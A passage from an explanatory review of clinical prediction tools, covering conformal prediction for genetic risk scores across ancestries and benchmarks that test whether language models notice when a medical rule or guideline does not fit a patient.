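3. For a new patient, they try each possible outcome in turn and calculate how strange it would be.
4. They keep every outcome that is not too strange compared with the calibration set.

The comparison in the last step uses a p-value:

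p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration patients, and k is the number whose strangeness score is at least as high as the new patient's would be under the outcome being tested. The method rules out an outcome if its p-value is at or below a chosen error level, α. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the true outcome's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. It therefore falls among the strangest 5% at most 5% of the time, so with α = 0.05 the method rules out the true outcome for at most 5% of patients.

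This error limit can be nearly useless for rare outcomes. If 70 out of 1,000 patients have a stroke, a tool may make 50 errors and still meet a 5% limit. If all 50 errors are among the stroke patients, the tool wrongly rules out stroke for 71% of them. The class-by-class version, called Mondrian, prevents this by calibrating each outcome separately. It compares the new patient with past stroke patients to test whether a stroke is plausible, and with past patients who had no stroke to test whether no stroke is plausible. The error limit then applies within each group.

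In the example below, the calibration set contains 19 patients who had a stroke and 19 who did not, and α is 0.10.

| New patient's predicted risk | Stroke patients with this risk or lower | p for stroke | Other patients with this risk or higher | p for no stroke | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 of 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 12 of 19 | 13/20 = 0.65 | No stroke |
| 9% | 7 of 19 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5 of 19 | 6/20 = 0.30 | None, because both are plausible |
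| 30% | 16 of 19 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 1 of 19 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Stroke |

Both outcomes can also be implausible. This happens if the model separates the two groups so well that it leaves a gap between their risks, and the new patient falls in that gap. The sepsis model in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* flags patients for a clinician's review when survival and death both remain plausible.

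The limit applies to the share of stroke patients for whom the method rules out stroke, not to the share of "stroke" answers that are wrong. Because strokes are uncommon, most "stroke" answers may be false alarms.

This kind of conformal prediction also misses some unfamiliar patients. Suppose a typing error raises someone's predicted risk to 95%, higher than anyone's in the calibration set. The p-value is then 20/20 = 1.00 for stroke and 1/20 = 0.05 for no stroke, so the method predicts stroke as confidently as it can. To catch such a patient, developers would have to include distance in the strangeness score or run a separate check.

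### Genetic risk scores in people with diabetes

A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Most of these scores come from studies of people of European ancestry and predict less well in other populations. *Translating polygenic risk scores for clinical use by estimating the confidence bounds* introduced Mondrian conformal prediction for such scores but tested it only in people of European ancestry. Kodji, Attaoua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction*, applied the method across ancestries in people with type 2 diabetes.

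Their model was a logistic regression that combined ten polygenic scores with sex, age at diagnosis, years with diabetes and four measures of genetic ancestry. The scores used 598 variants from studies of more than a million people of European descent. The researchers trained the model on 4,098 people of European ancestry from ADVANCE, a diabetes trial, and tested it on three groups in the UK Biobank. The model's task was to identify people with a stroke, a heart attack or an eGFR below 60. Some of the strokes and heart attacks had happened before people joined the study, so the task partly involved recognising past disease.

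The table shows the share of people who received a confident prediction, meaning exactly one outcome remained plausible. The error level α is in brackets.

| Outcome | White British (17,574 people) | South Asian (1,145) | African or Caribbean (749) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10.3% (0.047) | 13.8% (0.082) | 20.4% (0.117) |
| Heart attack | 10.4% (0.052) | 10.1% (0.058) | 12.8% (0.063) |
| Low eGFR | 20.7% (0.045) | 23.4% (0.046) | 30.3% (0.041) |

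The method gave no answer for most people in every group. It gave confident predictions more often for people of African ancestry, who differ most from the training data, than for White British people. For stroke, their higher error level explains at least part of this difference, because a tool that is allowed more errors can answer more often. It cannot explain the result for low eGFR, where their error level was slightly lower. Evidently, unfamiliar ancestry did not make the method withhold answers more often.

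The error levels differ because accuracy was measured only where the confident group contained at least ten people with the outcome and ten without it. The group of African ancestry included only 43 people with strokes, so Kodji and colleagues had to raise the error level for stroke to 0.117 to reach that minimum. The next table gives the accuracy for people of African ancestry, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

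| Outcome | Confident predictions | People among them with the outcome | AUROC, conformal method | AUROC, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 153 | 10 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.87 (0.74–1.00) |
| Heart attack | 96 | 10 | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) | 0.85 (0.73–0.97) |
| Low eGFR | 216 | 13 | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |

The comparison method ranked people by the risk that an ordinary logistic regression predicted, then kept those with the highest and lowest risks, choosing the same number of people as the conformal method. It was about as accurate as the conformal method in all three ancestry groups. The 2021 study had found an advantage for conformal prediction, but Kodji and colleagues attribute this mostly to an unequal comparison, in which only the conformal method could use age and sex. Conformal prediction lets users set an error level in advance, but it does not make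 the underlying model better at distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk people.

The AUROCs of nearly 0.9 are probably too high. The researchers calculated them by fitting a new logistic regression within each confident group, rather than by scoring the original predictions. These regressions had 17 predictors and as few as ten people with the outcome, so they could fit chance patterns. The researchers' own check suggests this problem. Among all White British participants, the AUROC for low eGFR was 0.79, based on 207 people with the outcome. When the researchers randomly reduced this group to the size of the African group, the AUROC rose to 0.94, based on ten people with the outcome, although the error level and the share of confident predictions hardly changed. The researchers caution that this does not show that smaller samples improve performance.

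Despite these high AUROCs, when the new regression classified people of African ancestry as having a stroke, it was right for only 20% of them (confidence interval 13% to 80%).

The main analysis defined low eGFR using the 2009 kidney equation, which includes a race factor. Switching to the 2021 equation raised the number of people of African ancestry with low eGFR from 47 to 62. An error check based on the old definition would have counted a correct warning about any of those 15 additional people as a mistake.

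### The assumption behind the error limit

The error limit depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the calibration patients could have been drawn in any order from the same population. That assumption is in doubt when a patient may not resemble the people on whom a rule was tested. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does not account for this when it describes the method as mathematically guaranteed for samples that differ from the training data.

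Kodji and colleagues acknowledged the problem and measured the method's error rate, meaning how often it ruled out the true outcome. With α at about 5%, the model trained on ADVANCE had an error rate for heart attack of 2.7% in White British people and 7.6% in people of African ancestry. They also trained a model on White British participants in the UK Biobank, which removed many differences between the two studies. Its error rate for heart attack in people of African ancestry was 9.9%, or about 74 people when the limit was 37. For low eGFR, error rates ranged from 6.7% to 11.1% across the groups and models.

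The results for stroke looked better. The model trained on ADVANCE had an error rate of 2.5% in people of African ancestry, or about 19 people. But this figure combines people with and without strokes, so it does not test the separate error limits that the Mondrian version is meant to provide for each group. If all 19 errors had been among the 43 people with strokes, the method would have wrongly ruled out stroke for 44% of that group, even though the combined error rate was half the promised limit.

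Even when patients are exchangeable, conformal prediction limits only the average error rate across all of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same error rate for every kind of patient without further assumptions about the data. A tool with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 5% of its patients.

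Calibrating on people from the patient's own group would restore the guarantee for that group, but it requires recorded outcomes. With n calibration patients who had strokes, the smallest possible p-value for stroke is 1/(n + 1), so ruling out stroke at the 5% level requires at least 19 such patients. Half of the 43 people of African ancestry who had strokes would barely be enough, and would leave few for testing. Alternatively, giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new patient can correct for a different mix of patients, but not for genetic variants whose effects differ between populations.

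### Genetic distance says little about one person

A patient's genetic distance from the training data might be a better warning than a broad label such as "African ancestry", since it tracks accuracy on average. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* found a correlation of −0.95 between this distance and accuracy averaged over 84 traits. Accuracy declined with distance even among people of European ancestry.

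In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined prediction errors for individual people. They built polygenic scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people in the UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 others. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in the size of people's errors. For most of the traits, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of this variation than genetic distance did, but still very little.

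Both findings can be true because average accuracy can fall steadily with genetic distance while individual errors still vary widely. A height score will be less accurate across a large group of people genetically distant from the training data, but many of them will get a better prediction than someone close to it. A flag based on genetic distance can therefore indicate that a score has been less reliable for people like this patient, but not that this patient's score is wrong.

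The warning would also have to depend on the trait. Wang and colleagues found that group accuracy for white blood cell counts fell almost to zero at a short genetic distance, whereas for type 2 diabetes the share of cases that the score detected rose with distance. Factors other than ancestry also affect performance. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations* reports better performance in people who were younger, male, not overweight and free of high blood pressure.

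### Who goes without an answer

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a tool that gives no answer when it is uncertain can widen existing disparities, because a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. The tool may therefore withhold answers most often for the groups with little data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) explains that withholding uncertain predictions usually improves average accuracy, so the tool appears to work well unless someone checks each group separately.

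The usual reply is that a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer. A false "low risk" can lead a doctor to cancel a test the patient would otherwise have had. The diabetes study supports this concern. The model trained on ADVANCE gave people of African ancestry slightly more confident predictions about heart attack than it gave White British people, and it exceeded its error limit only in the African ancestry group. That group might have been better served if the model had abstained more often.

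Whether abstention helps depends on what happens next. Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 80% of cases when it gives an answer, but gives none for 10% of patients in a well-studied group and 40% in a less-studied one. If nobody notices the missing answers, 72 of every 100 patients with sepsis are caught in the first group and 48 in the second. If forcing the alarm to answer for everyone in the second group caught half of the 40 skipped cases, the total there would rise to 68, probably with more false alarms. If each missing answer instead prompted a doctor to examine the patient, and doctors caught 80% of those cases, the total would be 80.

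Developers can also try to make abstention fairer. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a method that adjusts an existing model to meet limits on both abstention and group disparities, and reports that moderate abstention can remove the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. However, equal statistical treatment does not guarantee fair decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions with the help of lists of plausible answers. Disparities in their decisions were larger with lists that contained the right answer equally often for every group than with ordinary conformal lists, probably because groups that are harder to predict need longer lists, which help less. Giving every group lists of similar length reduced the disparities.

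A clinic that used the diabetes model would need a plan for patients who get no confident prediction, because they would be the majority. Among people of African ancestry, the method made no confident prediction of stroke for about 80%, of heart attack for 87% and of low eGFR for 70%. For kidney disease, the clinic could simply test the patient's blood for creatinine and cystatin C, which would measure current kidney function more directly than a genetic score does.

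## Tests that change one decisive fact about the patient

Developers who have a prediction model's training data can measure how much a new patient differs from the patients in it. The training text of a large language model is vast and mostly unpublished, so outsiders have to test the model's answers instead. One such test is the paired-case test, in which researchers write a patient case, change one fact that should change the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes.

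### Why pairs reveal more than overall accuracy

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for everyone with a disease except people with a certain allergy, and 5% of patients have the allergy. A model that ignores allergies and always recommends the drug is right for 95% of patients in an ordinary sample. A paired-case test presents every patient twice, once with the allergy and once without. The model gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs, because a pair counts only if both answers are correct.

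Pairs also help explain a wrong answer. A model that fails an unusual case may have learned nothing about the disease. If it gets the ordinary version right and the altered version wrong, it more likely learned the usual rule but missed the exception.

A model could still do well by changing its answer whenever anything in the case changes. A good test therefore includes a third version, with a change that should not affect the answer.

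### Guideline cases with one changed variable

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with both kinds of change. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases from clinical guidelines and made two altered versions of each, with one variable changed per version. One change altered the action the guideline recommended, and the other did not. The tested models received the guideline passage and all the relevant patient facts, so they had to apply the rule but not remember it. They answered each version separately.

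| Correct out of 100 | Qwen3.5-9B | Same model, trained on answers written from guidelines | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 66 | 72 | 74 |
| Altered case, same action | 61 | 67 | 70 |
| Altered case, different action | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| Original and same-action case both correct | 47 | 52 | 59 |
| Original and different-action case both correct | 35 | 41 | 51 |

Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model with 9 billion parameters. MedGuideX-9B is the same model after extra training on "executable guidelines". The researchers had GPT-5.4 turn guideline recommendations into decision trees, then converted the trees into 2,793 short computer programs. Each program gives the recommended action for an invented patient, and rerunning it with one input changed shows whether the action changes. For the middle column, GPT-5.4 wrote the training answers after reading the guideline, without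 running a program.

Qwen3.5-9B got 66 original cases right, but in 31 of those it failed the version that called for a different action. Some of these failures had causes other than a missed exception, because the model also failed 19 of the same 66 cases when the change should have made no difference. The exception itself may therefore explain about 12 failures (31 − 19). The corresponding figure for MedGuideX-9B is 8 (23 − 15). The training seems to have made the model steadier in general as well as more sensitive to exceptions.

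With 100 pairs, each of these shares has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The rise from 35 to 51 correct pairs is probably real, but MedGuideX-9B's lead of 10 pairs over the middle column could be due to chance. The results are also weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger and were not included in this test.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the reference answers, so any mistake it made counts against the tested models. Converting a guideline into a program can also lose an exception. One guideline on urine samples from children calls for a catheter if staff cannot reliably collect a clean sample without one. The program made from it could recommend collecting the sample both with and without a catheter. Putting the exception first changed the reference answers in four of the six training examples that applied the program to an altered patient.

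Shen and colleagues also graded the models' reasons. A reply passed only if it identified the deciding fact, applied the right rule and any exception, and reached the right action. MedGuideX-9B chose the right action in 68% of all 300 cases, but two language models used as judges passed its reasoning in only 59% and 60%. Roughly one in eight of its correct actions therefore lacked an adequate reason. A medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 verdicts by one of the judges, so automated grading of reasons appears workable.

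Of the scores described here, this one comes closest to grading whether the AI flags a rule that does not fit the patient. However, the guideline recommends some action in every case, so "this guideline does not cover the patient" is never the right answer.

### Diagnoses that should change

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis on a much larger scale, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case, which repeats most of the control's story but replaces the key findings with those of a competing disease. The benchmark is named after the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps a person from noticing a better one.

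The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = (pairs with a correct control diagnosis that the model repeats for the trap) / (pairs with a correct control diagnosis)

The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of correctly diagnosed controls for which the model also diagnosed the trap correctly.

| Model | Control correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate | Trap correct, given control correct |
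|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

Out of 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 controls correctly. In the trap versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 28 times, found the new one 16 times and named another disease 10 times. Models fell for traps especially often with diseases such as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and early HIV infection, whose symptoms resemble those of common conditions such as flu or anxiety.

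Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns too well. The last column offers less support for that idea. After a correct control diagnosis, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were equally likely to get the trap right. Claude's bias trap rate was lower because its wrong answers were more often a third disease. Lingshu-7B had the lowest rate in the table but solved only 3% of the pairs, so a low bias trap rate means little unless the model also solves many pairs.

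In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the symptoms that should have changed the diagnosis, so a doctor reading the answer would see no sign that the case was unusual. In the rest, it mentioned those symptoms but analysed them too little or explained them away.

The way the researchers made the cases limits what these percentages mean. They started from an existing dataset and kept patients whose correct diagnosis and closest competing diagnosis had almost equal probabilities in that dataset, within half a percentage point. Even a control case was therefore close to a toss-up, which may explain why GPT-5 got only 54% right. Language models then wrote the patients' stories and replaced the key findings. An edit could replace several findings at once, so MedEinst does not always isolate a single fact.

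GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both checked the pairs and took the test. For a pair to be kept, at least two of them had to agree that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. If anything, this overlap should have helped them, since they helped decide which pairs to reject. Their poor results suggest that it is much easier to confirm that a story fits a named disease than to think of the disease unprompted. Four physicians also reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% sound, but reviewing pairs is easier than diagnosing the cases without knowing the intended answers.

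As a remedy, the researchers propose a system that lists what each candidate disease should cause and penalises a diagnosis if the expected findings are missing. Built on the open model Qwen3-32B, the system raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 11.9% to 24.2% and lowered the bias trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8%. It had first been run on training cases with corrections from GPT-5, so some of the gain may come from earlier exposure to the 49 diseases.

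### Recognising a guideline and applying it

Shen and colleagues gave models the relevant guideline passage. In practice, a doctor may describe a patient without mentioning any guideline, so the model has to know which one applies. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, using a benchmark they named CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 and generated a conversation for each.

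The conversations were used for two tasks. In the first, a model had to identify the recommendation in a conversation and name the guideline it came from. In the second, the model had to continue a conversation, and a judge model scored whether the reply followed the recommendation.

| Model | Parameters | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
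| GPT-5 | not published | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 32 billion | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 7 billion | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

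Llama-3-8B and GPT-5 recognised almost the same share of guideline recommendations, so they would have scored about the same on a quiz of guideline content. But GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many recommendations.

The gap between recognising and following recommendations arises partly because only the recognition task shows the model the recommendation, which makes it easier. The guidelines also come from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and some may disagree, so a reply can break one guideline while following another. The judge model's scores agreed substantially with clinicians' scores, so scoring mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

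GPT-5 named the right guideline less than a third of the time. Low scores like this matter because a useful flag has to name its guideline, as the kidney drug guidelines showed. A model that can search for the guideline should do better.

CPGBench tests whether a model uses a recommendation that fits the patient. It has no matching cases in which the same recommendation would be wrong, so a model that applied recommendations too widely could still score well.

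### Whether declining can earn credit

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MEGA-CDP. In its main format, a model receives a full guideline and a patient case. If the guideline contains a rule that directly applies, the model must state the guideline's conclusion. Otherwise it must state that the guideline is not applicable.

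A model can rarely earn credit on the benchmark by answering "not applicable." The researchers used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees of yes-or-no questions. Each route from the first question to a conclusion became one case. This produced 42,353 cases, and 7,458 of them formed the test. The case-writing instructions required each case to lead to exactly one conclusion, so "not applicable" could be correct only if the tree gave it as the conclusion. The researchers describe no such cases, so a model that declined out of caution would normally lose a mark.

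In a second format, the model sees the guideline but has to question a simulated patient to learn the facts.

| Model | Correct conclusion, full case given | Correct conclusion, after questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 26.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 57.6% | 4.1% |

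When given the full case, GPT-5.4 matched the guideline's reasoning steps more closely than the other 15 models did, but its final conclusions were only slightly more accurate than those of the small Qwen3-8B. It may have phrased its conclusions differently from the reference answers, or it may have declined to answer more often. The published results do not separate refusals from wrong conclusions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model answered incorrectly or declined to answer.

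Part of the drop in the second format came from models failing to complete the dialogue as instructed. GPT-5.4 completed 75% of its dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%. The format also leaves out a common reason for declining, which is that the necessary information is unavailable. The simulated patient answers every question with "yes" or "no", and makes up a plausible answer if the case does not contain one. The dialogues therefore never include a patient who doesn't know whether they are allergic to penicillin, or a blood test that nobody has done.

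### Exam questions with something missing

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested abstention directly. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical collections and made four versions of each:

1. the original question;
2. the original with an added option to abstain;
3. the question without key details, which GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed;
4. the question without those details, but with the option to abstain.

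Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was medically appropriate for 78% of them. The tested model abstained on only 13% of those. The annotators agreed with 71% of its abstentions, so its main fault was answering when it should have abstained. These percentages would fit a sample of as few as 49 questions, in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 that called for it. If the sample was that small, the true abstention rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 5% to 28%.

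Model size and instructions to reason step by step made little difference to how often the tested models abstained. Qwen models abstained slightly less often in "thinking" mode, which makes them reason at length before answering.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, counting how many answers remained plausible for each question. Adding the option to abstain raised this number far more than removing essential details did. Some of that increase may have occurred simply because there was one more answer to count. Even so, the models should have become much less certain when a question was missing the facts needed to answer it.

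In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", instead of removing the patient's details.

| Model | Parameters | Correct on the original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
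| GPT-4o | not published | 78.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not published | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 49.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 | not published | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 75.0% | 15.6% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions but abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a number, and GPT-5's average fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on the altered ones. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, so the abstention rate alone would understate its caution.

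The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", is also a problem. The question still contains every fact about the patient, and only the correct answer is missing from the options. A model that knows the right answer therefore has reason to reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the closest remaining option. "None of the above" would have been fairer. Removing a decisive fact about the patient, as Machcha and colleagues did, is the more relevant test of whether a model can detect mismatches.

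### The missing test

A model should get credit for a flag only if it states that a rule does not fit the patient and gives the reason. MedEinst, CPGBench and MEGA-CDP score diagnoses, advice or the steps that lead to a conclusion. Shen and colleagues score reasons, but only for patients the guideline covers. The two abstention tests offer refusal as one choice in a list, so a model that guesses it gets the same credit as one that notices the problem. The kidney drug test by Yeh and colleagues included patients the guideline does not cover, but gave no credit for pointing this out.

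A better test would use pairs in which one changed fact makes the rule unsuitable. For example, the first version could be:

> A 62-year-old man is in hospital after a planned knee operation. His creatinine is 2.0 mg/dL today and was 2.0 yesterday. What is his eGFR? I need it to choose an antibiotic dose.

The second version would be identical except that yesterday's creatinine was 1.0. The 2021 kidney equation gives an eGFR of 37 both times, but that figure is unreliable in the second version because creatinine has doubled in a day. A good reply to that version would be:

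> I would not use eGFR to choose this dose. The equation gives 37, but it assumes a steady creatinine, and his has doubled since yesterday, so his kidneys may be filtering much less than that. I suggest repeating the blood test, measuring his urine output, and asking a pharmacist or kidney specialist about the dose.

A test that graded only the number would accept 37 for both versions. Instead, a model would earn credit for the pair only if it gave 37 without a flag in the first version and flagged the doubling in the second. A model that always or never warned would fail. A third version, in which yesterday's creatinine was 1.9, would check that the model does not flag every small change.

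The results should include the rate of false alarms as well as the share of pairs the model answers correctly. Mismatches are much rarer in a clinic than in such a test, so a model whose flags are mostly correct in the test could still give mostly false alarms in practice.

Researchers should also run the test without telling the model that it may decline, because offering that option was enough to affect the models in Machcha and colleagues' study. The test would also need current models, since the newest large models in the results above (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) all have stronger successors. A model from later in 2026 may well detect the doubled creatinine, but a high score on any of these benchmarks would not show that it does.

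## What calculators and product labels record about the people tested

To flag a mismatch between a rule and a patient, a model needs information about the people the rule was tested on. The rule itself usually doesn't include this. The 2021 kidney equation consists of constants and exponents, which don't show that only 41 of the 8,254 people whose data it was based on were over 80. A decision aid has to get that information elsewhere, such as from a record attached to the calculator or a legally required label.

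### Mistakes in the calculators themselves

MedCalc-Bench (2024) is the most widely used public test of whether language models can calculate medical scores. It covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website many US doctors use. A model reads a patient's case and a question, such as what the patient's eGFR is. If the calculator is an equation, the model's answer must be within 5% of the reference answer.

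In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) compared all 55 programs with their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. The program for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation used 0.7 instead of 0.9 as the reference creatinine for men, which lowers the result by 26% for every man whose creatinine is above 0.9. The 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 would get an eGFR of 13.7 instead of 18.5. Another program misspelled "liver disease", so it gave no patient any points for it. A third used an older version of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. Several errors carried over into the reference answers, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

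The same audit also tested models with the calculator's specification in the prompt, so they didn't have to remember the formula. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, then solved 140 of 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. Of its 58 failures, 19 were apparently due to faults in the benchmark. MedCalc-Bench had therefore been measuring memory for formulas more than clinical skill.

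A specification lists the formula, the inputs with their units, and version notes. It does not describe the people researchers tested the formula on. A model can follow the specification perfectly and calculate the result correctly for a patient the formula does not fit.

### Cases where the right answer is no answer

GPT-3.5 matched patients with calculators for MedCalc-Bench, and GPT-4 extracted the inputs from each case. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1,047 test answers by having five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each one independently, and generally accepted a new answer if at least four agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

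Three physicians then worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%). The researchers chose these cases for their large disagreements, so 20% is not the accuracy of the whole benchmark. The errors still matter for training, because a small model trained on the original answers matched the physicians 38% of the time, compared with 52% for an identical model trained on the new ones.

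For 66 of the test cases, the new answer was that nobody could calculate the score. One error that Ye and colleagues describe is a true mismatch between patient and formula. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, and doctors use a formula to correct for this. The benchmark applied the formula to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The arithmetic works anyway. In one common version, a sodium of 140 and a glucose of 40 mg/dL give:

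140 + 0.024 × (40 − 100) ≈ 138.6

The result looks normal, but it corrects for a dilution that never happened. Ye and colleagues want benchmarks to keep such cases and give credit for declining to answer. But their instructions allowed Gemini to answer "unknown" only if data were missing, so it would have given a number for a patient who had complete data but was unlike the people tested.

### Choosing a calculator and checking eligibility

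Two newer benchmarks include questions that describe a clinical goal without naming the calculator. Neither scores separately whether the patient is eligible for it.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks in a simulated hospital, where they had to search a patient database and look up references. It scored whether the model finished the task, chose the right calculators, found the right data and got the right numbers. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,268 cases and 77 calculators, and scored the choice of calculator, the extracted inputs and the final result.

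Both benchmarks test eligibility indirectly, since a model that picked a children's score for an adult would presumably lose a mark. But Zhu and colleagues dropped tasks for which too few calculators were available, and Zhao and colleagues built their harder cases only from patients with enough information for every score. The expected answer therefore never seems to be that no calculator suits the patient.

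Zhao and colleagues also built a system that checks the inputs before it calculates. It first confirms that every input is present, is the right type, is one of the allowed options, and has the correct units. It then compares the inputs with the patient's notes. An age of 88 is a valid number of years, so it would pass the first four checks even if the researchers who developed the score had enrolled nobody over 75.

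### Attaching information to a formula

In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) attached a metadata file to each of 11 calculators. Each file describes the calculator's purpose, evidence, use and inputs in a standard format that software can read. When a user asks a question, the chatbot retrieves the most relevant file and passes it to GPT-4o. If the question calls for a calculation, GPT-4o collects the inputs and a separate, tested program does the arithmetic.

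| Type of question | GPT-4o alone | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, in full sentences | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| Calculation, in medical shorthand | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| What a calculator is for and what it needs | 75.2% | 100% |
| Technical details, such as the software version | 21.0% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o alone could not have known which software version the researchers had installed. But the results show that a model can reliably report what a well-organised file contains. Kumar and colleagues do not describe a step that compares the patient with the people the evidence came from, although their design could include one.

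Their calculators were MDCalc's most popular in December 2024. They included both the MDRD kidney equation and its replacement, as well as the 2013 heart risk equations that PREVENT has since replaced, so such a file needs dates.

Shyam Visweswaran and colleagues maintain a public online database that records whether clinical algorithms use race or ethnicity. It covers risk calculators, laboratory reference ranges and drug recommendations. A hospital could use it to find leftover race adjustments, but a formula without a race term can be based on an even narrower group of patients. The 1976 kidney formula, which has no race term, was derived from 249 hospitalised Canadian men and was among MDCalc's ten most popular calculators.

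### A record that software could check

The example below shows what a fuller record might look like for the Pooled Cohort Equations, the 2013 heart risk equations. The participant numbers come from the US guideline that introduced the equations.

```json
{
  "rule": "Pooled Cohort Equations",
  "output": "10-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke",
  "published": 2013,
  "age_range": [40, 79],
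  "exclusions": ["heart attack", "stroke", "heart failure",
                 "coronary stent or bypass", "atrial fibrillation"],
  "countries": ["United States"],
  "years_enrolled": [1968, 1990],
  "participants": 24626,
  "share_women": 0.56,
  "recorded_race": {"White": 0.83, "Black": 0.17},
  "successor": {"rule": "PREVENT", "date": "2026-03"}
}
```

The guideline recommended the score for people aged 40 to 79. The range of 40 to 75 given earlier comes from advice on who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. The record lists race because the original studies recorded race, not genetic ancestry.

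Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Chicago has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. She has never had a heart attack or stroke, and her record lists her as Asian. The software would take these steps:

1. It looks for a successor and finds PREVENT. Normally it would switch to that rule and load its record, but suppose this clinic has not installed PREVENT yet.
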